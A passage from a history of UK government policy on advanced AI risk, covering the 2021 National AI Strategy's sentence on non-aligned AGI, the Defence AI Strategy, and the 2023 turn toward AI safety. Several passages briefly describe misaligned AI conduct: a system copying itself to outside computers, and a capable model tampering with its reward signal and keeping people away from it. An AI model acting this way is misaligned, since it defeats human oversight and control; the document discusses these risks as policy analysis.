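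Five days before the Cabinet Office replied, the government had published its National AI Strategy, which included a sentence on non-aligned AGI. The Cabinet Office thought it might be impracticable to plan for unlikely existential risks, while the Office for AI said that the government should take one such risk seriously. These positions are consistent if officials thought AGI was not so unlikely, or if taking a risk seriously did not include planning for it.

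### The reply and the Resilience Framework

The government replied to the Lords committee in early 2022 and published the UK Government Resilience Framework that December, in place of the promised strategy. The government created a Head of Resilience and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk, but did not create the Office for Preparedness and Resilience. A Head of Resilience could coordinate departments but, as part of the government, would find it harder to criticise ministers publicly for neglecting a risk. The main commitments were about emergencies in general, and none assigned advanced AI risk to a department.

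The Lords debated the committee's report on 12 January 2023, more than 13 months after its publication and six weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Rees (2023) told the House that "we are still in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent mega-threats".

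## The 2021 National AI Strategy and its sentence on non-aligned AGI

In 2021 the Cabinet Office doubted that the government could plan for unlikely existential risks. But in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, which the Office for AI published on 22 September that year, ministers told Parliament that they took one such risk, non-aligned AGI, seriously.

### A strategy for growth

Ministers wanted Britain to remain among the world's leading AI countries for the next ten years, and their strategy had three "pillars". The first was to invest in what AI developers need, such as skilled people, data, computing power and finance. The second was to spread AI to every industry and region, and the third was to govern it to protect the public without discouraging innovation.

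A summary near the front of the strategy groups 39 actions into those for the next three months, the next six months, and a year or longer. Ministers promised new visas for AI specialists, a review of Britain's computing capacity, a national programme to coordinate AI research, a consultation on copyright and patents, and a pilot hub for technical standards. They also promised a white paper on regulation in early 2022. Two of the actions concerned advanced AI risk.

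The strategy states that the government had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, but gives much less detail about future spending. According to slides by Tom Rodden, the chief scientific adviser at DCMS, an action plan would follow the Spending Review and set out the level of investment. The journalist Chris Middleton (2021), in *National AI Strategy*, pointed out that most of the detail in this ten-year plan covered only the next 12 months.

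### The sentence and its surroundings

The National AI Strategy states that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", along with the changes, impossible to foresee, that such AI would bring to Britain and other countries. The sentence is a paragraph of its own on page 60, at the start of the last section on governance.

The rest of the section begins with present dangers, such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure. Officials then distinguish between "bad actors using AI" and "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", which the MPs of 2016 and the peers of 2018 had not done as clearly. The distinction matters because a government can catch bad actors but has to change how developers build AI if the system itself is unsafe.

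An earlier passage, on pages 17 and 18, is in some ways stronger. Officials acknowledged that people had predicted great advances in AI since the 1950s, and that these had always remained "about 20 years away". They conceded that AGI might sound like science fiction, but wrote that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They linked to a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* headed "Yes, we are worried about the existential risk of artificial intelligence". They wrote that the government would focus first on existing systems, but that its "firm stance" was that it should watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

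Directing a technology is much more ambitious than taking a risk seriously, and nothing else in the strategy would have given the government the means to do it. The companies closest to AGI were private and mostly American. The passage also ends awkwardly, with the claim that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up", which suggests that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious. A misaligned system can be dangerous without being conscious if it is capable and badly directed, like the imaginary bank's system.

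The two passages contain about 300 words each and together fill less than two of the strategy's roughly 65 pages. That is still far more space than any earlier government strategy on AI had given the subject, and the wording makes clear which danger officials meant.

### The actions attached to it

The governance pillar ends with ten numbered actions, and the last two concern long-term risk. Action 9 was to coordinate work across government "to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". Action 10 was to work with national security officials, defence and leading researchers to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The section on page 60 contains several more commitments, and the summary near the front adds another, to set up "horizon scanning functions", meaning staff who look out for future developments.

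| Action | Owner | Deadline | Outcome by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess long-term AI safety and risks across government | Office for AI | None | No published assessment |
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning on AI safety | None named | March 2022 | No public sign of a new function |
| Work with security, defence and researchers on catastrophic risks | None named | A year or longer | No public account |
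| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | "The government" | None | No public unit with this job |
| Treat narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | "Central government" | None | No public account |
| Review the approach to emerging technologies in the National Resilience Strategy | Cabinet Office | None | A framework replaced the strategy and gave advanced AI risk to no department |
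| Explain how defence would develop and use AI | Ministry of Defence | December 2021 | Published in 2022 |
| Support safety through the research programme's emphasis on AI theory | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | A year or longer | Launch not reported in the July 2022 progress report |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act against "potentially concerning actors" | None named | A year or longer | Act in force, but it covers acquisitions |

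None of these promises came with a sum of money, and only three had an identifiable organisation in charge and a task it could finish. The horizon scanning had the most definite deadline, but it appears in the summary and not among the ten numbered actions. In the numbered list, officials described the work on catastrophic risks as an effort to "anticipate and prevent" them, but in the summary they wanted to learn what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", which adds the aim of promoting AI and replaces prevention with mitigation. Several people probably edited these passages without comparing them.

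The Act is the only item that involved a legal power. It lets ministers intervene when the acquisition of a company or other asset could harm national security. They could use it if a hostile state tried to buy a British AI laboratory, but not to control what the laboratory builds.

### Who put the sentence there

The public record does not show who wrote the sentence. The technology minister, Chris Philp, said at the launch that the Office for AI had led the work and spoken to "literally hundreds" of organisations and people (*Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*). He had been in his job for about a week. Dorries was also new, since Oliver Dowden had still been the responsible secretary of state in July. Philp and Dorries are therefore unlikely to have asked for the passage, although they could have removed it.

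Philp thanked the AI Council, which had published its Roadmap in January and then gathered views from the wider AI community. The council and the Alan Turing Institute also ran a survey that fed into the strategy. The council may have passed on someone's concern about AGI, but no member has publicly claimed responsibility for the sentence.

The best clue to the drafter's source is the strategy's resemblance to *Future Proof*, a report by Ord and colleagues that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had published three months earlier. *Future Proof* recommended that the government track progress in AI, hire technical specialists and give researchers more computing power. In the strategy, the government promised to monitor AI progress more precisely. Under action 9, officials gave evaluating "technical expertise in government" and "the value of research infrastructure" as two examples of how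 they would assess long-term AI risk. These are odd examples, because the number of computer scientists in government doesn't show how dangerous AGI would be. They would make more sense if the drafter was working from *Future Proof*, or a briefing based on it, and rewording its requests for money so that the Treasury would not object.

Some people in the effective altruism movement have credited *Future Proof* with the passage. They may be right, but the resemblance between the two doesn't prove it. The AI Council also cared about expertise and computing power, and the same researchers had been giving officials similar advice for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, mentions the section on page 60 without attributing it to anyone. Anderljung had contributed to *Future Proof* and worked in the Cabinet Office, so he was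 better placed than most historians to know its origin. He may not have known, may have thought it improper to say, or may not have been interested in the question.

Most likely, an official in the Office for AI knew the argument and drafted the passage with ideas from this network, and the other departments accepted it because it required nothing of them. Early drafts or officials' emails could confirm or refute this.

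### How people received it

Philp did not mention AGI or catastrophic risk in his launch speech. He listed more than a dozen things the government would do, from supporting computing lessons for children to opening a defence AI centre. On regulation, he promised to keep intervention to a minimum "while avoiding any public harm where there is evidence it exists". That test can't be met before an AI catastrophe, because there would be no evidence of the harm until it happened. The UK government's press release put forward the research programme and a scheme to spread AI beyond the industries already using it.

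Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, and Toby Ord warmly welcomed the strategy in a joint statement. They said the government was "taking a leadership position" by recognising its responsibility to anticipate the risks of a transformative technology. They praised its commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring, safety research and computing power for academics, though on computing power ministers had promised only a review. But they said the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding in the upcoming Spending Review", and offered their centres' help.

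They had a stake in the passage they praised, since they worked at two of the institutions likely to gain influence if ministers acted on it, and Ord had made many of the same proposals in June. But public praise is also a sensible way to hold a government to a vague promise, because it records a generous interpretation before anyone can retreat from it.

Other readers saw the strategy as economic and research policy. A commentary from the University of Birmingham traced it to the 2017 industry review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, and called it "reassuringly familiar". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised its plans for research, public data and partnerships with developing countries. Middleton asked whether Whitehall had the expertise and skills to make the strategy work. That question also applied to action 9, since officials without technical staff would struggle to judge how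 quickly AI was improving.

### The Action Plan of July 2022

Ministers had promised detailed, measurable plans for the strategy before the end of 2021. They published them on 18 July 2022 in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), better known as the AI Action Plan. It reported on departments' progress and did not mention AGI, catastrophic risk, long-term AI safety or horizon scanning.

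Lack of space does not easily explain the omission, since officials mentioned a satellite-based map of crops grown in England and an online tool for finding AI companies. They also reported on at least six of the ten governance actions, including the assurance roadmap, the transparency standard and the standards hub. The three clear omissions were actions 8, 9 and 10, which all concerned safety. Action 8 was to update guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector.

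The Action Plan also lists funding since the strategy: £117 million for doctoral training centres, £35 million to help businesses adopt AI, and £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation. The government also announced more scholarships and twice as many fellowships for leading researchers. Recipients could have chosen to study alignment, but ministers did not announce a programme for it, so Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh's condition remained unmet.

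Work may have taken place even if a progress report does not mention it. Action 10 involved the security services, who do not publish their conversations, and officials sometimes leave out unfinished work. These explanations are less convincing for the horizon scanning, which had been due four months earlier and was not obviously secret. In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute was still urging the government to reform the Office for AI so that it would provide "a better foresight function". Some such function may therefore have existed by then, but if so, the well-connected institute thought it inadequate.

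### Regulating uses of AI

On the same day, ministers published the UK Government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) in place of the white paper due early that year. The UK Parliament's *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a written ministerial statement, rescheduled the white paper for later in 2022, but it did not appear until March 2023. Kwarteng and Dorries signed the forewords to the strategy, the Action Plan and the regulation paper, so the change of tone did not come from a change of ministers.

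The government proposed six principles for AI. Companies should use it safely, make sure it is secure and works as designed, make it suitably transparent, and consider fairness. A person or company should always be legally responsible for it, and people should be able to contest its decisions. Existing regulators would decide what each principle meant in their own fields and would try guidance or voluntary measures first. Parliament would not need to pass a law at first.

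Ministers wanted to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". They asked regulators to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" instead of uses of AI that pose "low or hypothetical risk". The latter phrase groups risks that officials have reason to think improbable or mild with risks that have not happened yet. Loss of control over AGI was hypothetical in 2022, but that did not make the risk low, and an existential catastrophe would remain hypothetical until it was too late to regulate. A regulator who followed this instruction would have had good grounds to ignore the danger that the same ministers had said they took seriously ten months earlier.

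The main text doesn't mention AGI. Its one clear reference to long-term risk comes near the end, where officials wrote that they would need to consider how to ensure "an effective and holistic horizon scanning function" for immediate and long-term risks. They may have meant a separate function for the new regulatory system. But if the Office for AI had set up its own horizon scanning by March, this was an obvious place to mention it.

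### A model with many uses

The regulation paper illustrates general-purpose systems with a start-up that has built a customer service product on a large language model and wants to sell legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The company hesitates because it cannot tell how much it will cost to comply with the rules. Under the new regulatory system, each regulator would publish its requirements, ideally in coordination with the others, and the company could spend less on lawyers and more on its product.

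This would solve the start-up's problem, but suppose the underlying model tends to invent facts and state them confidently. The Financial Conduct Authority might notice bad investment advice and the medicines regulator bad medical advice, and each could act within its own field. But the fault lies in the model, which another company trained, possibly abroad, and neither regulator supervises that company. They might not even discover that their problems had the same cause. The main body for sharing information was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of four regulators that did not include the medicines regulator.

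Officials defended their approach partly by arguing that new risks were unlikely to "develop in a consistent way across the entire economy". A fault in a widely used model would develop in almost exactly that way. Officials knew about such models, since the UK Government's table of examples included language models and listed their problems as privacy, harmful content and bias. The same table listed "safety and control risks" under driverless cars rather than language models.

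Rules about how AI is used would also come too late if a developer lost control of a very capable model during training or internal tests. The principles could in theory apply to anyone whose activities create risk, including developers, but no regulator had a remit to enforce them on AI laboratories as such. For example, the financial regulator could supervise the imaginary bank, but not the outside computers to which the system had copied itself.

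There was still a good case for the government's approach. Most known harms came from particular uses, and a health regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI agency would. A fixed list of dangerous systems might also have gone out of date within a year. Officials admitted there were gaps and said they would consider whether a new institution should "anticipate future challenges" and whether regulators needed new powers. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Alan Turing Institute found more ordinary weaknesses, such as regulators' lack of AI expertise, coordination and resources. The government invited comments until 26 September, by which time Liz Truss, who was prime minister for 49 days, had replaced Boris Johnson.

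### A commitment or an empty sentence?

The sentence is the clearest mention of advanced AI risk in any government-wide AI strategy or policy paper that ministers published between 2016 and 2022. It used researchers' own vocabulary, and two secretaries of state signed the strategy's foreword. Neither the Commons committee of 2016 nor the Lords committee of 2018 had been as explicit.

Ministers also made a weak commitment. The main verbs in actions 9 and 10 are "coordinate", "assess", "work with" and "understand", and a department can claim to have done all of these after a few meetings. The horizon scanning was the exception because it had a date and somebody could check whether it existed, though nobody in Parliament seems to have done so.

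On the third measure, staff or money, there is no public evidence that the government had committed either by the end of 2022. Officials in the Office for AI must have spent some time on the passage, and a few may have kept working on the subject, but the government did not announce a post, team or grant for it. This is the strongest evidence against reading the sentence as a serious commitment. *Future Proof* had estimated that monitoring AI progress would cost £600,000 a year, and the government was willing to spend nearly 60 times as much on helping businesses adopt AI. On the fourth measure, a legal duty or power, ministers had no suitable one and did not propose one.

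Whoever drafted the sentence probably meant it, but the government as a whole did not treat it as a commitment. It is hard to name anything public that would have been different by the end of 2022 if both passages had been left out. The sentence did give officials and MPs a published position they could quote later, when the government had more reason to listen.

In February 2024, almost two years after the deadline for the promised horizon scanning, the UK Government announced that it was recruiting a team to assess and monitor "existing and emerging risks in AI" across different sectors. The government has absorbed the Office for AI, which was responsible for action 9, into the AI Policy Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

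## Advanced AI in defence and security documents, 2021 to 2022

Ministers attached commitments to their sentence on non-aligned AGI, including one that the Ministry of Defence would explain by December 2021 how it meant to develop and use AI. The ministry published a strategy and a companion policy about six months late. Its position was unusual for a department interested in AI risk, because it wanted the most capable systems it could get and would also have to deal with the consequences if they failed.

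### The Integrated Review, GCHQ and the cyber strategy

The UK Government first promised a Defence AI strategy in *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (March 2021), its Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy. It also said it would invest in a centre to speed up the armed forces' use of AI.

The Review treats AI mainly as an opportunity. Ministers wanted Britain to have a leading edge in it by 2030. Their case study of AI describes a partnership with industry and universities worth nearly £1 billion, and growing military investment in autonomy, cyber security, logistics and intelligence. It mentions ethics and regulation, but no danger. Elsewhere in the Review, ministers were more pessimistic about the coming decade and expected new military technologies to make conflict more likely and more intense. They also wrote that climate change and biodiversity loss could "threaten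 the future of humanity", but the case study makes no comparable statement about AI.

In the Defence Command Paper, published the same month, the ministry warned that future conflicts might be "won or lost on the speed and efficacy" of AI. It was concerned that the UK could fall behind.

GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had published an ethical framework for AI in February 2021. According to the Review, the framework was to guide GCHQ's own use of AI, in work ranging from fighting organised crime to disrupting other states' disinformation. This was a sensible precaution for an agency that handles large amounts of private data, but rules for an agency's own tools do not help it judge what an AI company is building.

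The Review also promised a new cyber strategy during 2021. Ministers listed microprocessors, secure systems design, quantum technologies and new forms of data transmission as examples of technologies vital to cyber power, but did not list AI. The plan was about hostile states and criminals, but it could still have reduced advanced AI risk a little, because an AI system that tried to copy itself to outside computers would have to get past the same defences as a human intruder.

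### What the armed forces wanted from AI

The UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022. In his foreword Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, complained that people too often spoke of AI as a potential threat. He asked readers to think of the AI devices in their homes and consider whether the country shouldn't defend itself with the same technology. The comparison is not reassuring, because errors in military AI can do far more harm than a smart speaker mishearing a request for music.

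More than 200 AI research programmes were already under way in defence. In May 2021 the Army had used AI on an operation for the first time, when soldiers tested a program that analysed terrain and other data to help them plan faster. The Navy was testing three boats that could find sea mines and divide the work among themselves after a single controller set the objective.

Officials took the threat from other countries' AI just as seriously. They cited a 2017 attack in which Houthi forces in Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed boat full of explosives. Such boats might only be able to follow satellite coordinates, but officials feared AI would make them far more dangerous. They also expected enemies to attack British AI systems, for example by corrupting the data used to train them.

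Officials included general AI in a diagram of how much independence a system can have. They listed it only at the top level, where a system makes its own decisions within goals that people define, as a technology that would make such systems possible. The alignment problem arises at this level, but the diagram comes with only a general note that the right amount of human oversight will vary.

### Extreme and existential risks

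The strategy's summary and its chapter on international security both commit the ministry to "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". In the chapter, officials added that they would adapt their risk management to the uncertainty. The commitment was notable because civil departments had no separate entry for AI in the public risk register.

However, officials did not explain what they meant by an existential risk. In the rest of the section they mentioned deepfakes that could paralyse national decision-making, semiconductor shortages, new weapons of mass destruction, and escalation at machine speed. All are serious, but none is a misaligned system, and the strategy never uses that term or an equivalent. Readers who knew the argument about AGI would recognise the word "existential", but others could reasonably take it to mean nuclear war.

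A later sentence makes the second reading more likely. "As an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat", officials wrote, before turning to what adversaries might do with it. This seems to deny the risk from unsafe future versions of AI itself, a risk civil officials had recognised nine months earlier. The drafters probably meant only that Britain shouldn't regard AI as an enemy, since they discussed malfunctions elsewhere, but the sentence is odd in the same section as a commitment on existential risk.

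The origin of the commitment is better documented than that of the civil strategy's sentence on AGI. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, written a week after the strategy was published, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues said they had commented on parts of the drafts. They listed the passage on existential risks first among the commitments that reflected their recommendations. The seven worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI, all of which the strategy names as sources of expertise on AI ethics and safety. (It wrongly places the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, at Oxford University.) They had an interest in claiming influence, and officials might have written the passage anyway, but the ministry had clearly let them see the text while it could still change it.

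### Arms races and accidental escalation

The ministry was more specific about races and accidents. It said there must be no "race to the bottom", in which countries pursue military AI without regard for safeguards. It also warned that some systems would "simply malfunction", especially if armed forces compromised on safety "in the rush to field new battlefield capability". The Leverhulme Centre had given peers much the same warning in 2017.

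The same officials wanted defence to "tolerate increased risk", to develop and deploy algorithms faster than its adversaries, and to deliver some of them within hours. They said their immediate challenge was to keep ethical issues and questions of trust from impeding legitimate development. Every country in an arms race could take both positions, sincerely opposing a race to the bottom while regarding its own haste as a reasonable response to the others.

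Officials also described how AI could start an unintended fight. Suppose two navies are watching each other in a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. One boat misclassifies a sudden turn by the other as an attack and rams it. The commander of the rammed boat does not know whether somebody ordered the collision, the two programs interacted in a way neither side had tested, or a third country had hacked one of them. The strategy lists all three explanations for unexpected behaviour and warns that reduced human involvement could create "spirals of violence and escalation".

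The proposed remedies were codes of conduct, other confidence-building measures, and talks that included potential adversaries. Officials also hoped to learn from finance, which has protocols to limit shocks in a fast and competitive market. Stock exchanges, for example, can halt trading when prices fall too quickly. But an exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it, and nobody has such authority over both navies, so they would have to agree on a similar rule before a crisis.

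The ministry promised to discover unethical or irresponsible uses of AI, attribute them and respond. This threat may deter a reckless government, but it could make an accident worse, because a government whose system has malfunctioned would have a reason to hide the fault when admitting it might calm the other side.

### Who had to act

The strategy states that "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Two units managed the overall effort. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, created in 2018, set policy, and the Defence AI Centre led on research and technical questions. The centre began work in April 2022, and in July Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) announced that it was operational and would help the armed forces use the "game-changing power" of AI. Responsibility for the dangers the strategy describes was divided as follows.

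| Danger | Promised response | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme and existential risks | Keep a broad perspective, and contribute wargames and scenarios to the government's wider analysis | No unit named |
| Countries neglecting safeguards | Publish Britain's policy, urge others to do the same, and work on norms at the UN | No unit named |
| Accidental clashes and escalation | Develop codes of conduct with allies, and talk to potential adversaries | No unit named |
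| AI in nuclear systems | Keep human political control, and study how AI affects nuclear, cyber and space systems | No unit named |
| Attacks on British AI | A "joint warfare centre", at first a virtual network | Defence AI Centre and Joint Force Cyber Group |
| Systems that are hard to test or explain | A framework for testing, certification and regulation | Head Office, Defence AI Centre, the equipment agency and the Defence Safety Authority |

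Dangers closely tied to equipment were more likely to have someone responsible for them, which is natural in an organisation built to buy and operate equipment. As a result, the department had only promised to think about existential risk, much as the civil strategy had.

### Human control over weapons

The companion policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), sets out five ethical principles for all military uses of AI, from recruitment software to missiles:

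1. **Human-centricity.** Staff must assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of an attack, throughout its life.
2. **Responsibility.** Identified people must answer for what a system does, and it must be clear how they control it.
3. **Understanding.** Those who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
4. **Bias and harm mitigation.** Those responsible must look for unexpected harms and reduce them, including harms that appear as a system learns.
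5. **Reliability.** A system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The ministry wrote these principles with the CDEI after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The CDEI had written little about advanced AI risk in its own reports, but the fourth and fifth principles apply to systems that keep learning after release. Witnesses had told MPs in 2016 that such systems were hard to verify.

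The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person does not have to approve each shot. The involvement could be supervising the weapon live or setting the limits within which it operates. The ministry gave the example of a ship that, under attack from hypersonic missiles, might have to open fire faster than anyone on board could react.

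Britain repeated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It now defined unacceptable weapons as those that attacked targets without appropriate human involvement. The earlier definition, which peers had criticised in 2018, depended on whether a machine could understand its commander's higher-level intent. The new wording is an improvement because it depends on what people do rather than on the machine's abilities, but "appropriate" is open to interpretation. An officer who sent out a drone like the Israeli Harpy after choosing the area, hours and type of target could claim to have controlled it by setting those limits, and the policy does not settle whether that would be enough.

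The government continued to oppose a new treaty banning autonomous weapons, an issue on which Des Browne and other peers had pressed ministers. It preferred to rely on existing humanitarian law and to agree on good practice at the UN talks. It argued that countries would struggle to agree on technical definitions of autonomy, and that any definition might soon be out of date.

### Control of nuclear weapons

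The strategy's firmest promise was that Britain would maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. Britain also encouraged other nuclear states to make the same promise.

The ministry said that AI could encourage escalation at machine speed, but could also reduce the risk of miscalculation by giving leaders better models and information. It therefore did not rule out AI in warning or communication systems, although *Future Proof* had wanted it to. The word "political" indicates who must be in charge, presumably the Prime Minister, but not how much time that person must have to decide.

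Even so, the promise differs from the ministry's commitment on existential risks in general. It concerns an identifiable decision and allows no exceptions for context, so a later government that delegated a launch to software would clearly have broken it.

### One system from design to use

A hypothetical example shows what the policy would require in practice. The Navy wants a gun that shoots down small drones approaching a ship and becomes more accurate with experience.

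At the start, the policy tells staff not to reject the idea merely because it uses AI. They should ask whether AI is the right tool and consider how the gun might affect sailors, civilians and the people it is aimed at. Next, they must establish who is responsible for each part, including parts supplied by outside companies. The designers must build in ways to interpret the system's decisions and choose training data that includes seagulls and rescue helicopters as well as hostile drones. Under the strategy, the supplier should disclose the system's limitations and keep up with research on technical AI safety.

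Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. This duty applies from the earliest study of the weapon to its adoption. It is legally binding, but it concerns whether a weapon can be used within the laws of war, not whether it might escape control.

If engineers cannot fully explain the gun's decisions, they must at least be able to audit its results to the satisfaction of the people accountable for it. They must also reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practical", the ordinary standard for dangerous military equipment. Meeting that standard means weighing the cost of each further precaution against the risk it would remove.

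The most important rule applies just before the gun enters service. Under the ministry's safety management system, "duty holders" are responsible for activities that could endanger life. A duty holder should not accept the gun unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. The burden of proof is on those who want to use the gun, so an officer with doubts can refuse it without proving that it is dangerous.

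Drones may reach a ship too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot at them. The captain could instead set the distance, speed and height at which an AI-controlled gun may fire, and switch it off near a harbour. Someone remains responsible for the gun until the Navy scraps it. If the ship moves from the open Atlantic to a crowded gulf, staff have to review again how reliable the gun is and who is responsible for it, because it learned from different conditions. If the gun hits a fishing boat, the Defence Accident Investigation Branch can investigate the cause without assigning blame.

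This is a good procedure for a gun, because everyone can see what the gun hits. It would be much weaker for a system that planned a whole campaign better than any general. The duty holder would have to judge plans that nobody on the staff could have produced. Tests could show that the system's past plans had worked, but not what it would do in a war unlike the exercises. The rule would then require the duty holder to refuse the system, but an officer might not do so if an enemy were already using something similar.

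### The critics and the ministry's answer

Whittlestone and colleagues welcomed the strategy but doubted that the ministry could keep its promises under its existing safety rules. The strategy repeatedly says that existing rules would apply to AI. Whittlestone and colleagues replied that such rules were often insufficient for modern AI and asked the ministry to reassess them. They also wanted it to rule out some uses in advance. They pointed out that a system whose settings are fixed after training carries very different risks from one that keeps changing while in use.

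Whittlestone and colleagues' second concern was the speed of AI adoption. In *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Jeremy Quin announced a plan to "dramatically accelerate" it. They thought the armed forces might sometimes gain more from "strategic patience", because an unreliable system offers no advantage over an enemy.

The ministry's ethics panel was another weak point. It was informal and purely advisory, it had met three times, and its chair was the senior official it existed to advise. Five of its 15 members, including the chair, held posts in the ministry or the armed forces. Another member was Richard Moyes, the campaigner who had given evidence alongside Owen Cotton-Barratt in 2016. But according to the policy, the panel had no part in the ministry's policy on autonomous weapons or on AI safety, the subjects on which outsiders had the most reason to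 want a say. Whittlestone and colleagues proposed a separate panel of experts on extreme risks from military AI, and offered to support it.

The ministry had anticipated some of this in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, where it argued that early limits would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compared AI to electricity, a hazard that warship designers deal with when they design the wiring, without first debating whether electricity is safe. It also thought that no single rule on human control could suit both a missile defence system and an office program. There were other checks besides the panel, since the Defence Safety Authority could set and enforce regulations and a separate expert committee provided technical reviews.

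The argument about context is sound and explains much of the vague wording. The comparison with electricity is less convincing, because engineers knew how to insulate a wire long before 2022, whereas the strategy calls the difficulty of testing AI "a significant risk" to the ministry's plans. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, a team that deals with safety during design may discover late in an expensive project that it can't be done, when the pressure to accept the system is greatest.

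The UK Ministry of Defence published more detailed directions on dependable AI in 2024, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). It also made senior officers in its organisations responsible for checking that staff had applied the five principles. The ministry still wanted speed, and in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* it announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and called for an "urgent and decisive step change".

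### Defence compared with the civil departments

The Ministry of Defence was more concrete than the civil departments about AI systems it would own. It had people who could refuse a dangerous system, an authority that could enforce safety rules, and accident investigators. The Office for AI had none of these. If the ministry had owned the imaginary bank's system, someone would have had to accept responsibility for controlling it before it was switched on.

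Unlike the Ministry of Defence, the civil departments explicitly named misaligned AGI as a danger, but neither they nor the ministry announced staff or money to address it. The ministry's procedures applied only to systems that it built, bought or used, and the companies most likely to develop AGI did not need its permission to train a model.

The defence strategy required every major part of the ministry to respond to it within six months, a senior board to review progress each year, and officials to update the whole document after two years. A member of the Commons Defence Committee could have used any of these occasions to ask which existential risks the ministry had considered, and who had considered them.

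## The turn to AI safety in 2023 and what it owed to the earlier years

At the end of 2022 no department had announced staff or money for advanced AI risk. Less than a year later, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety and opened a public institute to study the most capable models. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had looked at AI in 2016, began the first parliamentary work of the new period. On 20 October 2022 it opened an inquiry into the governance of AI, partly to examine the government's plan to leave this to existing regulators. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, before the committee held its first hearing.

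### What MPs heard in January 2023

At that hearing, on 25 January, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told the MPs that superhuman AI carried a particular risk that "it could kill everyone", according to The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*. He compared such a system to a dog trained with treats. The dog learns to do whatever leads to a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself without doing what its owner wanted.

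A very capable AI system trained to earn a high score might interfere with whatever produces the score, and would then have a reason to keep people away from it. This is harder to fix than the specification gaming John Reid had described to peers in 2018. Describing the task more carefully would not help, because the system no longer needs to do the task.

Michael Osborne gave evidence with Cohen. He had called general-purpose AI "a very distant prospect" in 2016, but now thought the "bleak scenario" was realistic and AI was a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. The release of ChatGPT can't fully explain his change of mind, because he, Cohen and Marcus Hutter had published a paper with the same argument about rewards in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

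Osborne took some hope from the world's record of regulating nuclear weapons. But nuclear inspectors are helped by how hard it is to enrich uranium in secret, whereas a trained AI model is a file that somebody can copy. The closest equivalent to uranium is probably the computer hardware needed to train a model. At the 2018 meeting of the APPG for Future Generations, Shahar Avin had suggested regulating that hardware.

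The MPs' interim report of 31 August 2023 listed existential risk as one of twelve challenges for the governance of AI. The subject had also come up in the committee's hearings in 2016, but the committee made no finding on it then.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The government published its delayed white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. According to the House of Lords Library, it set out principles for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as ministers had proposed in July 2022. The paper mentioned existential risk from AGI only briefly, as an example of the unlikely but very harmful risks that central government should monitor. ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had changed little in the government's main policy document on AI.

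Policy changed quickly after that. On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. They first presented it as a way for Britain to build and adopt safe models, not only to reduce danger. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister since October, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Downing Street's account included existential threats among the risks discussed. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, ten weeks after the white paper. Later that month the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce, which went on to concentrate on safety. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in April for slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI".

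Governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and agreed that understanding such risks was urgent, but they did not agree to limit what anyone could build.

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute during the summit. That autumn the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also set up a Central AI Risk Function to coordinate work on reducing AI risks, including loss of control. This was the first time the government had publicly assigned both staff and money to the danger, but the government still had no legal power over the companies that might cause it.

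### Who worked on it

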